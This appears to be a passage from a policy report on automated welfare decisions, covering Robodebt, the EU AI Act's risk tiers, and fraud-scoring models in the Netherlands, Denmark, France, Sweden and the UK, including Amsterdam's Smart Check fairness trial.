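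Most of them can choose between a quick fixed payment, of $1,750 or $1,000, and an individual assessment that may pay much more. Administrators expect to finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the assessed claims by July 2028. People get nothing if officials calculated their debts from income details they had supplied themselves, even if they spent weeks looking for payslips. The New Daily puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, well above the savings the government had hoped for.

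Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports serious corrupt conduct by two of them. Kate Chaney's *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by an independent member of parliament, names them as Mark Withnell, who intentionally misled social services officials during the preparation of the 2015 Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson, who intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the NACC blamed departmental failings for Morrison not noticing the misleading advice. The Royal Commission and the NACC considered different questions, since a minister can fail in his duty without being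 corrupt.

### Why the scheme was probably not an AI system

If an EU country introduced the same scheme today, its lawyers would first ask whether the program met the AI Act's definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide this definition into seven elements, and the program would satisfy most of them. It runs on a machine, has an objective, and can produce a debt figure without an official working it out, and that figure affects the outside world. The program doesn't learn after it goes into use, but the definition doesn't require it to.

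The remaining element is inference. Recital 12 of the Act excludes systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The European Commission takes inference to mean largely how developers build a system. Developers may train it on data, or give it encoded knowledge from which it can derive conclusions.

Officials decided that the Robodebt program should divide income by the number of fortnights, apply the benefit rates and subtract the result from what the person had received. No part of the calculation was trained on data. The European Commission's examples of software outside the definition of an AI system are similar, and include database filters that pick out records by fixed criteria, programs that calculate a population average, and forecasts that use last week's average temperature to predict tomorrow's. Robodebt used a year's average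 to estimate a person's income in a particular fortnight.

A claimant could still argue that a program that matches records and applies benefit law to them is AI because it reasons from encoded legal knowledge. The guidelines count some systems built on hand-written knowledge as AI, such as early expert systems for medical diagnosis, and mention matching and searching among the operations such systems may use. The argument seems weak for Robodebt, which performed one fixed calculation, but it would be stronger for software that worked through a whole benefits statute.

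The boundary between AI and other software is also unclear for some simple statistical methods. In its guidelines, the European Commission excludes certain systems connected with linear or logistic regression, which are standard ways of fitting a formula to data, and says that long-established use may indicate that a system does only basic data processing. Yet it lists fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as an example of AI, and many fraud scorecards use logistic regression. The Irish civil liberties group ICCL criticises the guidelines for leaving the definition unclear in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and a court could interpret the definition differently.

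If Robodebt falls outside the definition of an AI system, the bans, Annex III and the filter do not apply to it. It would otherwise fit point 5(a) of Annex III unusually well, because a public authority used it to reclaim essential benefits. The Dutch childcare model would probably be covered, although it only selected applications for an official to check.

### Should fixed rules be outside the law?

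The best argument for limiting these schemes to AI is that other law already governs ordinary software. Robodebt was illegal under Australian social security law, without any AI law. In Europe, data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, whether or not the software uses machine learning.

If risk tier schemes covered every fixed rule, they would also cover a lot of harmless software. The Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) explains that most automated decisions in the Australian federal government come from relatively simple rules. One of its examples is a program that approves a payment if the applicant is over 18. Requiring a risk management process and a conformity assessment for such a program would be hard to justify.

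A fixed rule is also easier to inspect than a learned model. The welfare department's lawyers could see what was wrong with income averaging before the scheme began. They could not have checked a model with thousands of learned parameters against the statute in the same way, and much of the documentation the AI Act requires is meant to make up for this.

Robodebt caused harm without machine learning. The department sent false demands to a very large number of people, left them to disprove the debts, and collected the money if they could not. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Royal Commission considered the removal of the human element at the outset a key factor in the harm. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission's finding that the system was "extremely rigid", because the coded rules stayed in place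 until somebody changed them. Without an official who may notice a mistake after a few cases, a program repeats it in every case.

The other law also worked slowly. A person who won at a tribunal cleared only their own debt, and the same rule still applied to everyone else. The Attorney-General's Department acknowledges that considerable harm can occur before complaints and court cases stop an unlawful program. The AI Act's duties apply before deployment. If officials had compared averaged income with payslips for a few hundred people, they would have learned how often the method was wrong.

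The department might not have acted on a test result. It already had legal advice against the scheme and, like Toeslagen, would have assessed its own compliance. A test would have helped most if someone outside the department had seen the result.

The limit also gives agencies an odd incentive to keep cruder methods. An agency that trained a model on payroll data to estimate when people had earned their money would probably be more accurate than one that assumed each person earned the same amount every fortnight, but only the agency using the model would take on the high-risk duties. The exclusion seems defensible in a law about AI, but only if some other law can stop a bad rule quickly, and Australia's laws did not stop Robodebt quickly.

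### Student grants and child benefit

Fixed rules have caused similar trouble in Europe. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, paid a higher grant to students who lived away from their parents and used a risk profile to choose whose address to check. Staff chose the profile's criteria, which assigned more risk to younger students, those in vocational education, and those who lived close to their parents. Students with a migration background came under suspicion far more often than others, although the profile did not use nationality or ethnic origin. In 2024 the government apologised and set aside about €61 million for more than 10,000 students, and the data protection regulator found the method discriminatory.

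The profile probably would not count as an AI system, because people had set the criteria and the points. A model that had learned the same three criteria from past investigations probably would count, and it could have selected the same students.

In 2025 the British tax authority, HMRC, suspended child benefit for about 23,500 families because Home Office travel data suggested that they had left the country and not returned. Many had only been on holiday. The data sometimes contained an outward journey but no journey home, for example when families in Northern Ireland flew out from Belfast and came back through Dublin. HMRC asked parents to show that they still lived in the UK. After press reports, it apologised and brought back a check of payroll records that it had dropped to speed up the process.

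The UK is outside the EU, so the AI Act would not have applied to HMRC. It probably would not have helped in an EU country either, because comparing a list of departures with a list of arrivals is ordinary data matching. As with Robodebt, the authority used a gap in its own information as evidence against the person and made them supply the missing information.

### What Australia has done since

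The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions, under which people could seek review and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. It also recommended considering a body to monitor and audit such systems. The government agreed to consider both. Australian social security law had allowed programs to make decisions since 2001, so more was needed than legal permission to use computers. In its 2024 consultation, the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 Acts with similar provisions and found them inconsistent. It proposed a framework that would cover both pre-programmed rules and machine learning, with safeguards that depend on the use.

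That framework still does not exist. The government consulted on it until January 2025 and published a summary that August. In July 2026 it again assigned the attorney-general to develop the framework, as one of five AI safety priorities, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells departments that a system needs express authority in legislation if it makes administrative decisions under an Act. That may prevent unauthorised automation, but an authorised system can still apply a wrong rule.

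From 10 December 2026, a binding federal duty will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions are made by computer programs, or with substantial help from them, and what kinds of personal information the programs use. The *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (OAIC, 2026), published by the privacy regulator, confirms that "computer program" includes pre-programmed rules, so the duty would have covered Robodebt. The department would have had to add a passage to its privacy policy, but it would not have had to notify the people affected, and they would have gained no right to contest a decision.

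Western Australia has gone further and, since 1 July 2026, has required bodies covered by its privacy law to tell people about significant automated decisions that use their personal information, explain on request how the automation works, and let them ask for human intervention. Under rules like these, a person who received a Robodebt letter could at least have asked an official to look at the case.

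Federal agencies have disclosed little about their use of automated decisions so far. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner looked at 23 agencies that had statutory permission to automate decisions. Only 17% disclosed that they automated decisions in the information that freedom of information law requires them to publish. For 74%, the office could not tell from public sources whether they automated decisions.

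Kate Chaney, an independent MP, tried to speed things up with a private member's bill in September 2026. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) says the bill would require openness about where government uses automation, human oversight with the power to override high-risk decisions, and a quick right to review. The bill covers automated decisions in general, so a department could not avoid it just by showing that its program did not use machine learning. The bill was still before parliament when OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) recorded its introduction. The government is unlikely to support it while working on its own framework, according to Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

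The dispute behind the bill was about home care for older people, not fraud. For most of a year, a tool decided how much funding they received, and staff could not change a result they thought was wrong. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that the government's later fix applies only to results that are "clearly incorrect". In June, UTS (2026), a Sydney university, published criticism of a separate bill to expand automated decisions in disability insurance. The critics would have worried less if the bill had covered only simple decisions that involve no discretion, which they compared to using a calculator. Robodebt is a difficult case for that view, because its arithmetic was correct but officials had chosen the wrong calculation.

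Australia still automates penalties. Under the targeted compliance framework, job seekers can lose payments for not meeting their obligations. The government began suspending some of the most severe penalties more than two years ago because of faults in the IT system and failures to apply social security policy properly. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the employment department confirmed these penalties would resume in late October 2026, with IT changes and better staff training under way. Welfare advocates objected that the department had not shown how it had dealt with the earlier unlawful decisions.

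## Welfare fraud scores that only choose whom to investigate

Robodebt turned mismatches into debts without any investigator looking at them. Most welfare fraud software only scores the people in an agency's records. An official then selects those with the highest scores, and investigators decide what happens to them. Agencies therefore tend to describe the score as a preparatory step. How the AI Act treats these systems depends partly on whether that description is right.

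### Rotterdam's risk score

Rotterdam has about 30,000 welfare recipients and investigates some of them every year. From 2017 to 2021 it chose whom to investigate with a machine learning model it had built with the consulting firm Accenture. The public knows a lot about this model because journalists spent two years asking authorities in a dozen countries how such systems worked. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities willing to share its code. When it faced possible court action, it also handed over the finished model, so the reporters could calculate scores themselves.

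The model used 315 inputs to give each recipient a score between 0 and 1. The inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, marital status, language skills and caseworkers' opinions of the person. Some were very personal, such as the length of the recipient's last romantic relationship. Others had no obvious connection with fraud, such as how often someone had emailed the city or whether they played sport.

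The model was a gradient boosting machine, which builds its score from hundreds of small decision trees. The first tree sorts past cases with a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is under 30 and whether they live alone, and makes a rough prediction for each group. Each later tree is fitted to the errors that remain, and the score is the sum of all the trees' contributions. Such models can use combinations of characteristics that a simple scorecard would miss. But no one can read a single characteristic's effect directly from the model, because living alone might raise one person's score and lower another's.

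The city trained the model on 12,707 past investigations. Not all of the people investigated had been chosen at random, so the training data held the most information about the kinds of people the city already tended to check. The model also could not process text, so the city reduced some of the caseworkers' written remarks to whether a caseworker had written anything. A note about a client's low self-esteem, perhaps written to get them help, could therefore raise their fraud score, and a compliment in the same field would have had the same effect.

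Reporters tested the model by inventing recipients, changing one characteristic at a time and comparing the scores. They concluded that it discriminated by ethnicity, age, gender and parenthood. Ethnicity was not an input, but poor Dutch language skills partly served as a proxy for it.

Officials ranked all recipients by score. Lighthouse Reports says they referred the top tenth for investigation, and that they selected about 1,000 people a year on average. A tenth of 30,000 people would be 3,000, so either the city ranked fewer than 30,000 or investigators did not get through everyone referred.

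Experts who reviewed the model for the reporters thought it performed little better than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, called it essentially "random guessing". In the worked example of 100,000 claimants, visits chosen by the invented system were seven times as likely to find fraud as random visits. If the ratio for the real model is close to one, being on its list is hardly evidence of fraud.

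A lottery would still have been fairer because it would have spread the needless investigations evenly. Rotterdam's model concentrated them on groups such as young single mothers and people who spoke little Dutch. A score based on characteristics that hardly change also tends to pick the same people each year, which a lottery would not. The reporters found a Moroccan-born mother of two, Imane, whom the city had investigated repeatedly although she had done nothing wrong.

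Estimates of welfare fraud differ widely. Consulting firms, which often sell the systems, put it at nearly 5% of benefit spending, according to Lighthouse Reports, while some national audit offices estimate 0.2% to 0.4%. These are shares of money, not people. If the same shares of claimants were cheating, about 30% of the people the invented system flagged would be cheating at the consultants' figure, and about 2% at the auditors'.

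Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021, after an outside review criticised it because recipients could not find out whether the algorithm had selected them, and because some inputs could produce biased results. Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer model.

### Denmark, France and Sweden

Denmark scores far more people than Rotterdam did. Its national benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark, runs up to 60 models, according to a 2024 Amnesty International report, *Coded Injustice*. One looks for people who claim benefits as single but may be living with a partner, and another for people with ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. The data include children's travel histories. Annika Jacobsen, who heads the data mining unit, asked a reporter, "Is it a violation that you are in the stomach of the machine?" and said her job was to catch cheaters.

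A person whom the agency scores and never contacts loses some privacy but no money. The more serious harm starts when someone acts on the score. Copenhagen selects only 13% of the unit's flagged cases for further investigation. This supports the claim that people, not the model, decide whom to investigate, but it may also mean that most of the flags are weak or that the city lacks the staff to follow them up. The percentage alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

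In France, the family benefits fund CNAF has scored households since 2010. Its benefits reach about 32 million people, including children. Each month it gives every recipient household a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of an overpayment, and inspectors use the scores to choose whom to check. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code of two older versions of the scoring system and published it in 2023. In those versions, a low income, unemployment, minimum income support, a home in a poor neighbourhood and working while receiving the disability allowance all raised the score.

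In October 2024 La Quadrature and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. They argued that it discriminated against poor and disabled people and used far more personal data than the task justified. CNAF says the score finds payments likely to be wrong and doesn't target the poor.

Both sides may be right about the facts. Minimum income support depends on earnings that recipients have to report every few months, so mistakes are more common than in a benefit that stays the same for years. An accurate model would therefore select mostly poor households for inspection. Improving the model would not settle whether that is legally justified. The score was trained on overpayments, so it was not designed to find households getting too little.

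Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used a model to choose whom to investigate among parents who claimed a benefit for staying home with a sick child. Investigators could ask banks and schools for data and interview neighbours. Reporters could not get the model, but they obtained records on 6,129 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017. The agency had picked 5,082 of them with the model and 1,047 at random.

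The Swedish data are valuable because they include a random group. This group gives an estimate of how common errors were among all claimants, which agencies seldom know, and it includes people with errors whom the model would have missed. The model disproportionately flagged women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree. It was poor at finding men and richer people who had broken the rules. Any agency could collect data like this by choosing some of its investigations at random, though some visits would find nothing.

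### The Dutch court ruling on SyRI

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, "system risk indication") linked data held by separate Dutch authorities. A law in force from 2014 allowed municipalities, the tax administration, benefits agencies and labour inspectors to combine 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, fines, debts, housing and education. The software compared the data with a risk model and produced a report on each person who seemed worth investigating. The authorities used it in a handful of projects, mostly in poorer neighbourhoods.

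Civil rights groups, a trade union and two well-known writers sued the state. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud is a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology to do it. But the government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, partly because people might adjust their behaviour, so nobody outside the government could check how the system reached its results or whether it discriminated. The court found that the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy.

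The state argued that a risk report had no legal consequences of its own, because an authority would still investigate before deciding anything. The court held that the report still had a significant effect on the private life of the person it concerned. This is the main court ruling so far on the argument that a flag is harmless, although the court was applying human rights law and did not assign the system to a risk tier.

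The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. But the ruling applied to only one law, and Rotterdam, which scored its residents on a different legal basis, kept doing so until the following year.

### Selecting Universal Credit claims for review

The UK is outside the AI Act, but its Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) relies on much the same argument. The department checks claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, through Targeted Case Reviews. *Targeted Case Review*, a guide from the advice organisation Welfare Benefits Unit, explains that a claim may be selected because the person is being paid too much or too little, or because there may be fraud. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), the first empirical study of the scheme, reports that millions of people will go through a review in the coming years.

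In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that the Department for Work and Pensions did not use algorithm-driven risk scoring to select Universal Credit cases for review (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2024). By November 2026 the department was testing an AI model to select them, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

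Reviews done without such scoring provide a baseline for the test. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), staff found 20% of the claims they reviewed in 2024–25 to be incorrect, fewer than the department had expected. The other four in five people went through a review although their claim was correct. The scheme still saved an estimated £581 million over three years, 11% more than planned. A model is useful here only if clearly more than one in five of the claims it selects are incorrect, and the department would need to keep a randomly selected group for comparison to check this.

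DWP has had mixed results with an earlier model of this kind. Since 2021 it has scored requests for Universal Credit advances, early payments to new claimants. In July 2025 it told Parliament that this model was about three times better than a control group at identifying high-risk requests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, DWP put the direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected after the model flagged them. That is at most about £700 per rejected request. DWP argues that its wider improvements to controls indirectly prevented far more fraud.

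The advances model also discriminated against older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. The Public Accounts Committee concluded that the department had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning. The committee's chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, said that departments must be open about such tools if they want public confidence (quoted in Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*).

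In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and said that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". This is compatible with the test, because a Targeted Case Review is officially a check on accuracy and comes before any fraud investigation. But while the department counts this way, a claimant whom the model selects for a review will not appear in any total of AI fraud referrals.

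A review can be serious even if it never becomes a fraud case. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes the case of Jane, a 64-year-old in Bristol. The Department for Work and Pensions knew she had a history of suicidal thoughts. She attempted suicide during a review that ran from August 2024 to July 2025 and ended with a demand for nearly £2,000. The department began another review less than three months later, although it is supposed to leave at least six months between them, and yet another in November 2026. The article does not say that a model selected her, and clearer records or a more considerate official might have prevented much of the harm. But an agency that calls reviews routine checks still has to take into account the people they seriously affect.

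### Is a flag only preparation?

Operators argue, with some force, that a score only decides the order in which officials do work they would do anyway. An agency with limited staff has to choose whom to investigate, and the alternatives include neighbours' tips and caseworkers' hunches, which can be just as biased and are harder to audit. If an investigation finds nothing, the person keeps their benefit.

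The European Commission rejects most of this in its draft guidelines. As with the Dutch childcare model, a human check does not change a system's class, because the system's intended purpose stays the same. Human oversight is also required of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if it were enough to take a system out of that tier.

Human involvement can still help a provider show that the system passes the filter. A system can pass in four ways, by performing a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has already finished, detecting deviations from earlier patterns of decisions, or doing preparatory work for an assessment. The Commission reads all four narrowly. Its examples of preparatory work are indexing, searching or linking files, and showing an official the relevant legal provisions. A system that evaluates the particular case goes beyond preparatory work, and one that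 scores or ranks information for the assessment does not perform a narrow procedural task.

A fraud score would not qualify for the filter even if the Commission had been more generous, because the filter excludes systems that profile people. Rotterdam's score did so by using personal data to predict whether a particular person was breaking the rules. The draft's example of a system that does not profile is one that customs officers use to assess shipments from their routing, contents and paperwork. A welfare office has no equivalent, since it always assesses a person or a household.

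So whether the system is on the list matters more than the dispute over preparation. The Dutch childcare model probably matched point 5(a) of Annex III because it held up applications, but Rotterdam scored people who were already receiving welfare. The European Commission gives no example of scoring existing recipients, but it says the entry concerns whether "beneficiaries are legitimately entitled" to what they receive, which suggests that it covers them. Its high-risk examples also include a score for the likelihood of fraud or long-term dependency, used when an authority evaluates eligibility for social housing or unemployment benefits.

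The wording of the list also suggests that point 5(a) covers these scores. Unlike point 5(b), on credit, point 5(a) has no exception for fraud detection, and legislators could have added one if they had wanted to leave out welfare fraud too. An agency could answer that it uses the score only to decide whether a visit is worthwhile, and that it assesses eligibility later. That argument seems weak, since the visit's only purpose is to establish whether the person should keep the benefit, but an example in the final guidelines would be a clearer guide than this inference.

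### When one route leads to the fraud team

The draft excludes from point 5(a) any tool that only indicates which body or official should assess an application, because such a tool does not evaluate eligibility. If a welfare office bought software that sends each application to either its ordinary team or its fraud team, the vendor could describe the software as allocating work.

Software that sends some welfare applications to a fraud team could accurately be described as assigning applications to teams, but it needs a reason to choose the fraud team. If the reason is a prediction that something is wrong with the application, staff can infer that prediction from the choice of team as clearly as from a score of 0.9. In a similar healthcare example, the European Commission considers a system high-risk if it assesses applications to determine whether an external body should examine them in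 depth. This holds even if a case handler decides whether to forward them, because the preliminary assessment is a decisive step. Sending applications to a fraud team looks much closer to this example than to allocating work.

Even if the vendor splits the product into one module that calculates risk and another that assigns files, the European Commission treats them as a single system if together they materially influence individual decisions. Hiring a contractor to run the software wouldn't take it outside point 5(a), which also covers systems used on a public authority's behalf.

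Some routing software is not covered even though it affects who gets checked. Software that sends applications in Polish to Polish-speaking officials does not evaluate anyone. If those officials happen to be stricter, Polish applicants will be investigated more often than others, and the classification would not reveal this. A practical test is whether someone could learn what the system predicted about an applicant just from knowing where the file was sent. They could if it went to the fraud team, but not if it went to the Polish-speaking officials. The test therefore gives roughly the same results as the draft, and it also misses the extra investigations of Polish applicants.

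The provider applies the test itself. If it relies on the filter, it has to register the system in the EU database, where regulators can find it, but if it concludes that its product is only an allocation tool, and so not on the list at all, it does not have to register anything. National authorities can re-examine a system's classification and fine a provider that used the filter to evade the rules, but they first have to find out that the tool exists.

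### The line to banned social scoring

The Act's ban on social scoring covers systems that evaluate people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to harmful treatment. The treatment must either occur in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did.

In its 2025 guidelines on banned practices, the Commission gives the example of an authority that looks for fraud in household allowances using data with no apparent connection to fraud, such as a spouse's nationality, whether the household has an internet connection, behaviour on social media or performance at work. An authority may, however, use lawfully collected data that are relevant to the allowance, because checking whether benefits go to the right people is a legitimate purpose.

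Rotterdam's model falls uncomfortably close to the banned example. A recipient's current household affects how much welfare they get, but the model also used the length of their last relationship and whether they played sport, which do not. Caseworkers had recorded some of the information while helping people find work. The city could argue that this was the same context, since one welfare office both helped people find work and looked for fraud. A recipient could answer that they shared the information to get help finding a job, not to be investigated.

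The guidelines do not specify how much unrelated data makes a score banned social scoring. Most of the model's 315 inputs may have been defensible, and in a model made of hundreds of decision trees, an input may have a large effect or almost none. The French score seems safer because it draws mainly on income, rent and family circumstances, which determine the benefits. Denmark's use of foreign ties is harder to defend, and Amnesty has argued that the Danish system may be banned social scoring.

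An operator can move a score from the banned tier to the high-risk tier by deleting the unrelated inputs. This improves privacy but may not much change who gets flagged, because the remaining inputs can carry the same information, as the age-BSN indicator did in the Dutch childcare model. The high-risk rules would at least require the provider to look for such effects.

### Systems already in use

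For now, the ban matters more than its narrow scope suggests, because it already applies and the high-risk duties do not. Public authorities also get extra time to comply for systems they already use, which creates an odd cut-off. An agency that introduces a fraud score in November 2027, just before the duties begin, has until August 2030 to comply unless it significantly changes the design first. That is two years and eight months longer than it would have if it introduced the score a few weeks later.

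By 2030 an agency that built its own model will need to have met the provider's obligations for it. As a public deployer, it must also register its use of the system in the EU database. If the system helps to make decisions about people, the agency must tell them that they are subject to a high-risk system. Rotterdam's recipients had no way of knowing that they were subject to such a system. An agency could probably comply by adding a standard sentence to its letters, which would tell recipients that a model exists without explaining why it picked them.

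The most uncertain point is what counts as a significant change. Refitting the same model to newer investigations probably doesn't, but adding a new database probably does. France's CNAF has replaced its model more than once since 2010, and an agency that does this is likely to lose the extra time well before 2030. An agency that leaves its model alone keeps the extra time, even though the model's errors tend to grow as fraud patterns and the population shift.

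## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare fraud model

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check (*Slimme Check*), a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigating. By the time it tried the model on real applicants in 2023, the city had taken most of the precautions that the AI Act will require for high-risk systems. Rotterdam, by contrast, told reporters that it had never tested whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its score for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The AI Act was only passed in 2024, so no law had put Smart Check in a tier. Amsterdam took the precautions because it wanted to avoid another scandal, which makes the project a good test of how much the high-risk duties can achieve when a provider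 is willing to carry them out.

### The model and its training data

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and sends suspicious ones to the investigations department. Investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and in some cases visit their home unannounced, and payments may be late in the meantime. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, a figure from Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advises the city on welfare policy. The city's model, Smart Check, was meant to take over the caseworker's first check and flag fewer applications, with a higher share of them flagged correctly. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

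Like the Dutch childcare model, Smart Check scored applications before anyone had decided on them, so it would very probably be high-risk today under point 5(a) of Annex III. Çapkurt (2025) concludes in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* that the model profiled applicants, so the city could not have used the filter.

The model used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, how many addresses they had on file and whether they had applied for benefits before. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnic origin. An earlier version had included year of birth. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the developers removed potentially discriminatory variables after the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected to treating age as a sign of fraud.

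Amsterdam chose a type of model called an explainable boosting machine. Like Rotterdam's model, it consists of many small decision trees, but each tree uses only one or two characteristics. Developers can therefore add up the trees for assets, for example, and draw the result as a single curve. An official can also see how much each characteristic contributed to an applicant's score. Smart Check flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

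The training data were the weakest part of the design. They came from 3,400 past investigations, which the city had labelled according to whether the case was worth investigating. More than half were labelled as worth investigating, while caseworkers in practice flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If staff had been harsher with one group, the model would learn to rate that group's cases as more suspicious than they were.

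Weerts (2026) explains in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Dutch human rights institute, that the data alone can't show why one group has a higher rate of recorded fraud. The group may commit more fraud, or officials may investigate it more closely. The records may also count mistakes as fraud, which would disadvantage people whose first language isn't Dutch.

### Why fairness measures can conflict

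To test whether the model treated groups equally, the city had to decide what to compare, and different comparisons can give opposite answers. Suppose an office scores 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 10% of group A's applications and 20% of group B's have a problem. For both groups, the model catches 80% of the applications with problems and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
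| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications with a real problem | 100 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 53% | 33% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 9% | 8% |

The model flags 10% of honest applicants in each group, so it is fair by that measure. But 53% of its flags in group A are wrong, compared with 33% in group B. To lower group A's figure to 33% while still catching 80 problems, the model could wrongly flag only 40 people in that group, or 4.4% of its honest applicants. Honest applicants in group B would then be more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group A.

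The conflict arises because base rates differ. When error rates are equal, precision is higher in the group where real problems are more common. Unless the model never wrongly flags anyone, both measures can be equal only if it misses a larger share of the problems in one group than in the other. Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed when base rates differ, which is true if the model must also find problems equally well in both groups.

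Smart Check's first version had this conflict. Among applicants who did not need investigating, it flagged 44% of those without Dutch nationality and 26% of those with it. Yet 33% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 40% of its flags on Dutch applicants, so either group could have cited a statistic showing bias against it. Judging by the figures, about 60% of the non-Dutch cases and 47% of the Dutch ones counted as worth investigating. It is unclear how much of that gap came from the investigators' own judgement.

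Amsterdam chose to compare the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged (the last row of the table). Officials reasoned that unfounded investigations do harm and that this harm should fall equally on every group. That makes sense for a system that can lead to penalties. But the measure understates the problem when a group has a smaller share of honest applicants, because the model can flag many of them and still wrongly flag only a small share of the group. By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off than Dutch applicants, but counting only the honest applicants in each group, they were 70% worse off.

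### Reweighting the past cases

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do, and found the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

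The developers knew the city would cancel the project unless they corrected the model, so they changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to Western cases that had been worth investigating and less to those that had not, and did the reverse for non-Western cases.

The following example uses invented numbers and a common version of the method. Suppose the training data contain 600 Western cases, 50% of them worth investigating, and 400 non-Western cases, 70% of them worth investigating. The overall rate is 58%. Each non-Western case worth investigating gets a weight of 58/70, or 0.83, and each of the other non-Western cases gets a weight of 42/30, or 1.4. The corresponding Western weights are 1.16 and 0.84. After weighting, both groups have a rate of 58%, so the model no longer gains accuracy in training by using characteristics that merely indicate a non-Western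 nationality. The method treats the original gap as an error. If the gap was real, the model learns from distorted data and will probably miss some cases worth investigating.

The correction worked by the city's measure. The share of people wrongly flagged became almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Men were still at a disadvantage, and the existing gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened. The city had not checked whether applicants had children. Reporters found the gap by writing tests that officials ran on the city's own data. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as a first. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in how often a flag was wrong also grew, as the conflict between the measures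 would suggest.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that fair results for migrants as a whole could still hide unfair treatment of a subgroup, such as migrant women.

### The live pilot

The city tried Smart Check on real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. By then the city had assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights and listed it in a public register. The application form told people about the algorithm and let them opt out, which nobody did. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision. The first employee worked through a six-question checklist so that they would not simply trust the flag.

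The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them, or 26%, according to Çapkurt. Caseworkers had flagged about 7%. The main accounts of the pilot don't give the number of flagged applications that were fully investigated or the number that turned out to have a problem.

These accounts also differ on whether the model did better than caseworkers. The city concluded that the model chose applications more effectively than the manual process, and openresearch.amsterdam reports fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased and that the chance of an investigation finding something hardly changed. A slight improvement in that chance might explain both accounts. The comparison is weak because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, leaving the city with no caseworker results from the same period.

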